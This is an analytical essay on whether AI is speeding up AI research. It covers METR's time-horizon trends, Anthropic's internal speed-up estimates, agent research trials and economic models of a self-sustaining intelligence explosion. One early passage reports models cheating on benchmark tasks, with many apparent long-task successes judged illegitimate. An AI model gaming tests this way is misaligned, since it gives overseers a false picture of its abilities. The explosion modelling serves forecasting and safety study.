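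An earlier METR study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. This gives some reason to expect progress in those fields too, although the horizons differed greatly between fields and the data were often weaker. A field whose horizon is shorter by a constant factor reaches any given horizon later. If the factor is 32, the delay is five doublings, or 18 months at the new rate.

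### Do the benchmarks overstate what models can do?

Benchmark scores can overstate how well models do real work. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, models repair real software and automatic tests check the repairs. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. Models also cheat. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on its tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR reviews suspicious runs and corrects their scores, but any cheating it misses still counts as success.

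Laboratories might also train for the test without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, METR's set contained only 14 tasks of that length, all on publicly known topics. A company that trained its models on similar problems could have shifted the trend by itself. The larger sets of 2026 make this harder, and the open problems in mathematics rule it out as a general explanation of the progress.

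The most serious evidence of a gap comes from the AI companies themselves. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own employees' work. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. The central estimates from the companies' figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

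Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. In November METR measured a horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success, so the horizon at 80 per cent must be much shorter. By the ratio Todd gave for Opus 4.6, it would be about two hours, roughly ten times OpenAI's figure. The 80 per cent standard is also harsh for real work, because some tasks may be impossible or badly explained. If nobody could do 15 per cent of the tasks, a model would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam considers this objection, and also the possibility that Anthropic, which has published much less, is far ahead of the other two.

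A constant tenfold gap would delay the dates in the table by about a year at the new rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence. But if the gap keeps growing, models could reach a horizon of one working year on METR's tasks in 2028 and still need people for much of a laboratory's ordinary work.

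## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

At Anthropic, models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and AI is probably the main reason. This estimate comes from METR, whose researchers spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data but could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded them. The second step of the argument requires AI to take over the research, and that has not happened. AI writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments, but people still choose most of the problems. When other researchers gave AI agents an open research question to work on alone, the agents did badly.

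### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published data about its own staff in June 2026, in the essay that said AI could not yet design its own successor. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its software, up from low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming tool, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

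Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Writing code is also only part of research. Even in *AI 2027*, a large number of superhuman programmers raises the pace of algorithmic progress only from three times the human rate to four.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, but AI also does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought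 a person would have needed four years to do this, but no one would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of research.

METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

A test of programming skill gives firmer evidence because the result is a measured running time. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the test measures how good Claude is at such work, not how much time Anthropic saves.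 The test code evidently has a lot of room for improvement, unlike code that already runs efficiently.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgement. It looked through sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for Mythos Preview.

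The person had chosen badly in every case, so a model could win most of them and still have worse judgement than people in general, as Anthropic said. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent means more, because all the models faced the same cases. But there were only 129 cases, which makes a gain of 13 points roughly two standard errors, so the gain is probably real but not precisely measured.

### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to about 2

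Anthropic has a particular reason to care whether the speed-up has reached a factor of two, because its safety policy includes a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic will have met this threshold when capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

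Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

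In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The published estimates rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz recalls that in late September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a new model. The system card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put it at about 1.7. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

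OpenAI's claims are harder to turn into a rate of speedup. In July it advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not mention this in the model's 81-page system card. Saving weeks on one project could speed up a whole laboratory a lot or very little. Ramez Naam estimated a time horizon of only minutes from OpenAI's figures on how its employees use AI. Those figures suggest that AI plays a modest role, at least in work it does without help.

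### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted it. The equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees worked on the study between 12 August and 29 October. METR's researchers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use Anthropic's released models for free.

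The public part of METR's case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments by a pseudonymous forum user, gives the new rate as about 29 points a year, which implies that the old rate was about 15.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Placing the hardest tasks further apart increases the number of points that recent models have gained. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models are also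 approaching full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

METR's estimate fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make their scores a worse guide and 1.9 the better estimate. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later improvement look larger.

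Alternatively, progress may have made a single jump with Mythos Preview, which was probably an unusually large model. The public models alone fit this explanation quite well, but the scores of newer, unreleased models kept rising at the faster rate, which is evidence against it. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. If so, progress has still sped up, but by less than METR's main figure.

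Most of METR's team concluded, from the index and everything else they had seen, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not be surprised if the true figure were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Readers can't check that judgement because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

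METR disclosed several other reasons a reader might doubt the assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and making models safe. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

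Anthropic's incentives conflict. Investors like fast progress, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But a high estimate also brings the company closer to its own safety threshold, and this one came out weeks after its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. The bigger worry is that METR's reasoning may contain an honest mistake that outsiders cannot find.

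### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up in October 2026 was due to AI, but stressed how uncertain this was. Taken literally, the guess means that AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up.

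Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Experiments need compute of their own, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR's guess gives it too little credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers suddenly get through more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. He used a formula from Greenblatt:

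software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI doubled Anthropic's research labour and the company doubled its R&D compute to match, software progress would double. The extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 2^0.55, or 1.46, so AI's labour would account for 46 per cent of the speed-up. Tadepalli likewise concluded that AI's share was less than half.

This depends on whether Anthropic really did expand its R&D compute so much. It had good reason to, but compute was scarce and getting more expensive in 2026. AI could fairly be credited with the extra compute in a history of this period, if Anthropic would not have found it worth buying otherwise. But the third step of the argument depends on what AI could do without more chips, and counting the extra compute is a poor way to predict that.

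### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra drew a much more dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment, arguing that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version.

Her argument begins with *effective compute*, the product of training compute and the savings from better algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Researchers improve only the algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to provide all the extra growth. If the overall pace rises by a factor a, and algorithms used to provide a share s of the growth, the pace of algorithmic progress must rise by a factor

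m = 1 + (a − 1)/s

If growth in effective compute doubles, m is 3 if algorithms used to provide half of the growth and 2.5 if they provided two thirds. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widened to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The calculation also assumes that gaining twice as many points a year on Anthropic's index means twice the growth in effective compute.

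Next, she assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If Anthropic's compute for experiments followed its earlier trend, labour must have risen by a factor of m squared, which is between 4 and 9.

Cotra's last step is to account for discoveries getting harder. Before AI helped much, laboratories kept up a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more compute. At a faster pace, they use up the easy discoveries sooner, but the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guessed that after several months AI's contribution would have to be about tenfold, though she thought substantially more or less was plausible.

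Cotra meant something stronger by this than having ten times the staff. Ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one, since they have to coordinate and often wait for one another. She compared the effect to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside.

The calculation magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table assumes that algorithms previously provided half of the growth, and it leaves out Cotra's last step.

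| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3, yet the two figures imply amounts of labour that differ by a factor of nearly ten. The assumption about experiments matters just as much. Greenblatt's exponents only reduce the 9 in the table to about 7. But if Anthropic increased its compute for experiments in step with its research labour, as Tadepalli thinks it had reason to do, then tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes only three times the labour. In that case, the doubling could be real even if the researchers were only about three times as fast.

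Cotra noted that her figure agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's employees say. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The agreement gives her figure some support, because Cotra did not use the polls in her calculation. But the calculation can give anything from 3 to 25, so it could have matched many different poll results.

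### The developers who got slower

People's estimates of their own speed may also be unreliable. In a randomised trial between February and June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower, although the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and METR has had trouble repeating it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a new trial that METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They are probably the people AI helps most, so the new trial is likely to understate the effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. Developers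 who ran several AI agents at once could no longer reliably report how long each task took.

METR nevertheless concluded that newer models speed developers up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the effect material and adds that some participants had kept tasks out of the study because they expected AI to do them quickly. It gives no figure that can replace the 20 per cent slowdown. So the best experiment on the subject is out of date, and its successor failed partly because participants found AI too useful to give up. The old trial is still a good reason not to take answers such as "four times" or "12 times" at face value.

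### Two research questions and six days

All these studies concern people working with AI. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do research without people. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not have seen the answers. Those researchers could also grade the results, drawing on their own months of work on the same questions.

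One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a certain kind of model is being given data that no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

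After their first setbacks, the agents gave up good ideas too soon and then stuck with a bad plan. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped them when the results were poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other gave up six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent more than 100 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could be built from the model's internal signals. One grader called this a "proof by example". When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

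The sample is tiny. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred solutions. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclosed this. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them to write up a failure. In a repeat of one of the experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes with different software. But Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, so the team could not test the company's strongest model, and newer models have come out since.

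Other systems have done better when judged by AI reviewers, which are easier to satisfy than human experts. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers score higher on average than papers accepted at two leading conferences. The AI reviewers that gave these scores included the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which Kirgis and colleagues found to be the most lenient of the tools they used. It had recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts rejected. ScientistTwo also took its problems and starting code from papers that people had already written.

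In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents had to find their own questions. They produced five complete papers, and the only research input from people was a sentence or two setting the area. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. The study concludes that agents now most need to get better at finding questions that matter.

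Agents do far better when they have a score to raise. Anthropic had a team of them work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

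### How much does human judgement hold research back?

People at Anthropic still make most of the important choices. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment, which were given their question, failed mainly by trusting weak results and continuing with a dead end.

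Anthropic argues that relying on people to set the direction of research may not slow it down much. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction is less than 10% of the work, people can do that part while Claude does the rest, and each person can direct many more projects.

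If setting the direction used to take 9 per cent of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed that up, it can make researchers at most 11 times as fast. Cotra's tenfold estimate is just below that limit. Either AI already helps a good deal with judgement, as the 129 cases tentatively suggest, or setting the direction takes very little time, or the true speed-up is smaller than ten. Checking Claude's work takes time too, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

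Laboratories might be able to train models to have better judgement if they had a reliable way to score it. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, and in fifteen rounds of revision they never recommended accepting a paper. A reviewer that can recognise bad research could in principle supply the rewards for training models to do good research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

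## Would AI that improves AI keep speeding up, or slow down?

The best published estimate is that AI progress would slow down if laboratories stopped adding people and compute and relied only on AI to speed up their research. For progress to keep accelerating under those conditions, each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Since early 2025, each point has made it about 9 per cent more productive at most. Both numbers are uncertain, and each new model is probably more useful to researchers than the last.

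### Adding AI to a model of research

Cunningham and colleagues build their test on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The pace at which algorithmic efficiency (A) improves, dA/dt, depends on how many people work on it and on the level A has already reached. A higher level can speed up improvement, because good methods lead to others, or slow it, because researchers have already found the easy ones.

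The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A measures the balance between the two. It is the exponent, 1 − b, in the equation at the start, dy/dt = y^(1−b). With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of A rises if this elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

AI that does research adds a second influence. Let C be the capability of AI models. A higher A raises C, because the same chips can train a better model, and a higher C raises dA/dt, because the better model helps to find the next improvement. The strength of this loop is the product of the two elasticities along it. Acceleration sustains itself when

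(elasticity of dA/dt to A) + (elasticity of dA/dt to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a 1 per cent rise in A uses up enough easy discoveries to slow improvement by 0.4 per cent. The same rise increases C by 1.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra capability speeds up improvement by 0.6 per cent. The loop then contributes 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the total is −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. At this total, progress fades, with each doubling of A taking longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the third takes two.

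If AI is twice as useful to researchers, the loop contributes 1.8, the total is −0.4 + 1.8 = 1.4, and progress accelerates. The first three doublings take twelve, nine and seven months.

AI can greatly speed up research and still fail this test. In the example, the total without any loop would be −0.4, and the second and third doublings would take 2.6 and 7 years. The weaker loop cuts these times to 1.4 and 2 years, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before.

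### Why ideas get harder to find

People tend to make the easy, obvious improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the elasticity of dA/dt (the speed of technological progress) to A (the level of technology) in such industries is well below 1, so steady growth takes ever more research effort.

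Improvements also seem to be getting harder to find in machine learning. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so has the laboratories' research effort, counting both people and compute for experiments. If percentage improvements in efficiency had stayed as easy to find, the extra effort would have made efficiency's percentage growth rate rise.

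The ratio of the two growth rates is the *return to research*, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. On these figures it is about 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, frames the debate around whether this return is above or below 1 for software. For human researchers, their estimates from the history of software agree with Bloom's pattern that progress without help from AI does not keep itself accelerating.

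Once AI research is fully automated, better algorithms also supply more researchers. If a laboratory halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Suppose each doubling of the workforce yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, a return to research of 1.2. The workforce then more than doubles again, and the cycle speeds up. At a return of 0.8, the cycle slows down. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that an earlier study of several kinds of software found that a return above one was possible, although the evidence was imperfect and mixed.

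This version of the argument assumes that research depends only on labour. If it also depends on experiments, and the compute for them stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort. With Ryan Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the return has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the cycle to speed up. The threshold would be lower if the AI researchers also became more capable, which is likely because the same advances usually make models both cheaper and better.

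### How close is the loop to the threshold?

To quantify their condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models Epoch AI has scored, multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a gain of about 6.5 points. One point therefore takes roughly 15 per cent more compute or algorithmic efficiency.

If the return to research is 1, research effort must rise by 15 per cent to maintain the pace of progress after efficiency rises by 15 per cent. So a one-point gain maintains the pace only if the better model makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have met this condition if switching to it had made Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

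The observed figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's spring 2026 staff survey reported a fourfold gain, which over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

This estimate is generous. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is very likely too high, and the answer describes people's own work, which is only one input to research. On Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour gives only 2.1 times the research effort, an increase of less than 5 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Ajeya Cotra's tenfold estimate for Anthropic in October is not directly comparable, because it refers to labour alone and the models behind it were better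 than Opus 4.8, so the gain has to be spread over more points.

Cunningham and colleagues still do not rule out crossing the threshold soon, because 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Eight points worth 2 per cent each, followed by eight worth 16 per cent each, would also give almost a fourfold gain, and the loop would then already be strong enough.

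Their second way of estimating the figure suggests it should rise as more of the research budget goes on running AI. Work from 2023 implies that a one-point gain in capability has the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, running AI would have to take up about half of the budget before each point added 15 per cent to total research effort. That share was probably still small in mid-2026, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

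The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training large models to tenfold a year for the whole process. The threshold would be 18 per cent at 2.5-fold growth and 7 per cent at tenfold, which the survey answer would already exceed. But the tenfold estimate fits badly with the rest of the calculation. Combined with training compute that grows four- to fivefold a year, it implies that the best index score should have risen by about 25 points a year, but the score rose by about 14. The threefold estimate comes closer, implying a rise of about 17.

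AI laboratories could narrow these ranges by disclosing some figures, without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how the laboratories divide their research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### How long could an acceleration last?

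Even if the loop passed the threshold, it might not stay above it, because the elasticities can fall as AI uses up the improvements it is good at finding. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use 50 units of compute, with AI able to improve only the second. Making that process a hundred times as efficient would cut the total from 100 units to 50.5. Training would then be almost twice as efficient, but further work on the second process could save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, since AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others.

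A METR experiment from July 2026 suggests how a spurt of progress might end. Researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with that of people who had worked on the same problem. The human labour had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found the first, easy improvements cheaply, but almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Their results came from a single run, so a better model or a different set-up might get further.

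The experiment is also relevant to a second feedback loop, which the calibration leaves out. AI can reduce the computing power it needs to run, so the same chips can support more AI researchers. In theory, this could push progress past the threshold even if the main loop fell short, but only if the extra researchers keep making discoveries.

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences described the same threshold in a way that resembles the spread of a disease. An epidemic grows when each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements in AI:

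R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, safety checks and training to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder research has become in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain in capability could raise productivity by 3 per cent, that half of this survives, and that research gets 1 per cent harder. Then R = χa/σ = 0.5 × 3/1 = 1.5, and the improvement leads to a larger one. If R is below 1, the improvement's effects die away.

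In the basic version of this model, spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing R. A laboratory could therefore advance very quickly with R below 1, and one with R just above 1 might progress at an ordinary pace at first. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled matters for the second step of the argument, but it does not show whether the loop sustains itself. To determine that, researchers would need to know whether each gain is becoming more effective at producing the next.

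An improvement also takes time to help with research, because a laboratory first has to build it into a working AI system. In Burtsev's model, this delay limits the speed of an explosion. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small lead can grow by at most 50 per cent per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however fast the research itself goes.

Toby Ord focused on this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argued that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed for each trip round the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. In the invented example that reached a total of 1.4, the tenth doubling of A would take a month and the twentieth only two days. A laboratory that still needed several weeks to train and test each model could not keep to that schedule. Growth could still be faster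 than exponential, with each model improving on the last by a larger factor, but it would remain finite at every date.

Burtsev also considered what happens if an approach to AI has a limit. In his simulations, research gets harder without bound as capability nears the limit, so R eventually drops below 1 however strong the feedback is. He placed human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way. Without feedback, his model reaches human-level AI in 2050, a date he took from surveys of experts.

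| Strength of feedback (a) | Does R ever exceed 1? | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | no | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | slightly, for a time | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | yes, for a time | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | yes, for a time | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured a, and Burtsev chose its values to produce different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts, but they do illustrate what a temporary acceleration could do. With a at 3, R is only slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches the human level, yet human-level AI still arrives eleven years earlier than without feedback. With a at 15, the acceleration also ends, but only after superintelligence has arrived. A limit on the explosion would therefore not be very reassuring if it lay well beyond human ability. A new kind of model could also move the limit and start another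 acceleration.

Burtsev also shows that two laboratories that learn from each other can have a higher R together than either has alone. For example, if each has an R of 0.7 on its own and gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, their combined R is 1.1. Studying one company, as METR did, could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry. Papers, open models and staff who change jobs all carry improvements between companies, although secrecy weakens the effect.

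### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

If AI supplies almost unlimited labour, chips for experiments may become the bottleneck. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson treats this as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. The strength of the objection depends on how well researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder, such as by designing each experiment more carefully or dropping bad ideas sooner.

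Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labour rises when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a laboratory with enough of one can manage without more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

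The difference is very large when labour becomes very cheap. The table shows research effort, starting from 1, when a laboratory multiplies its labour but keeps its compute fixed. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

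At 0.5, even infinitely many AI researchers could only double the laboratory's research effort. An explosion would then require discoveries to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. For each company and year, they collected or estimated the number of staff, average pay, the price of compute and the amount used for research. Then they looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as the relative prices changed.

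Their first specification gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies increased their compute per employee by an even larger proportion. This suggests that the two can substitute for each other, so on this reading a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

Their second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models, so it counts how many such experiments a company can run rather than how much compute it has. This gave an estimate of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

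The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. For example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models use a hundred times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. When the falling price of compute is used, this suggests that companies were replacing labour with compute, but when the rising price of experiments is used, it suggests that they had to keep paying for experiments because labour could not replace them.

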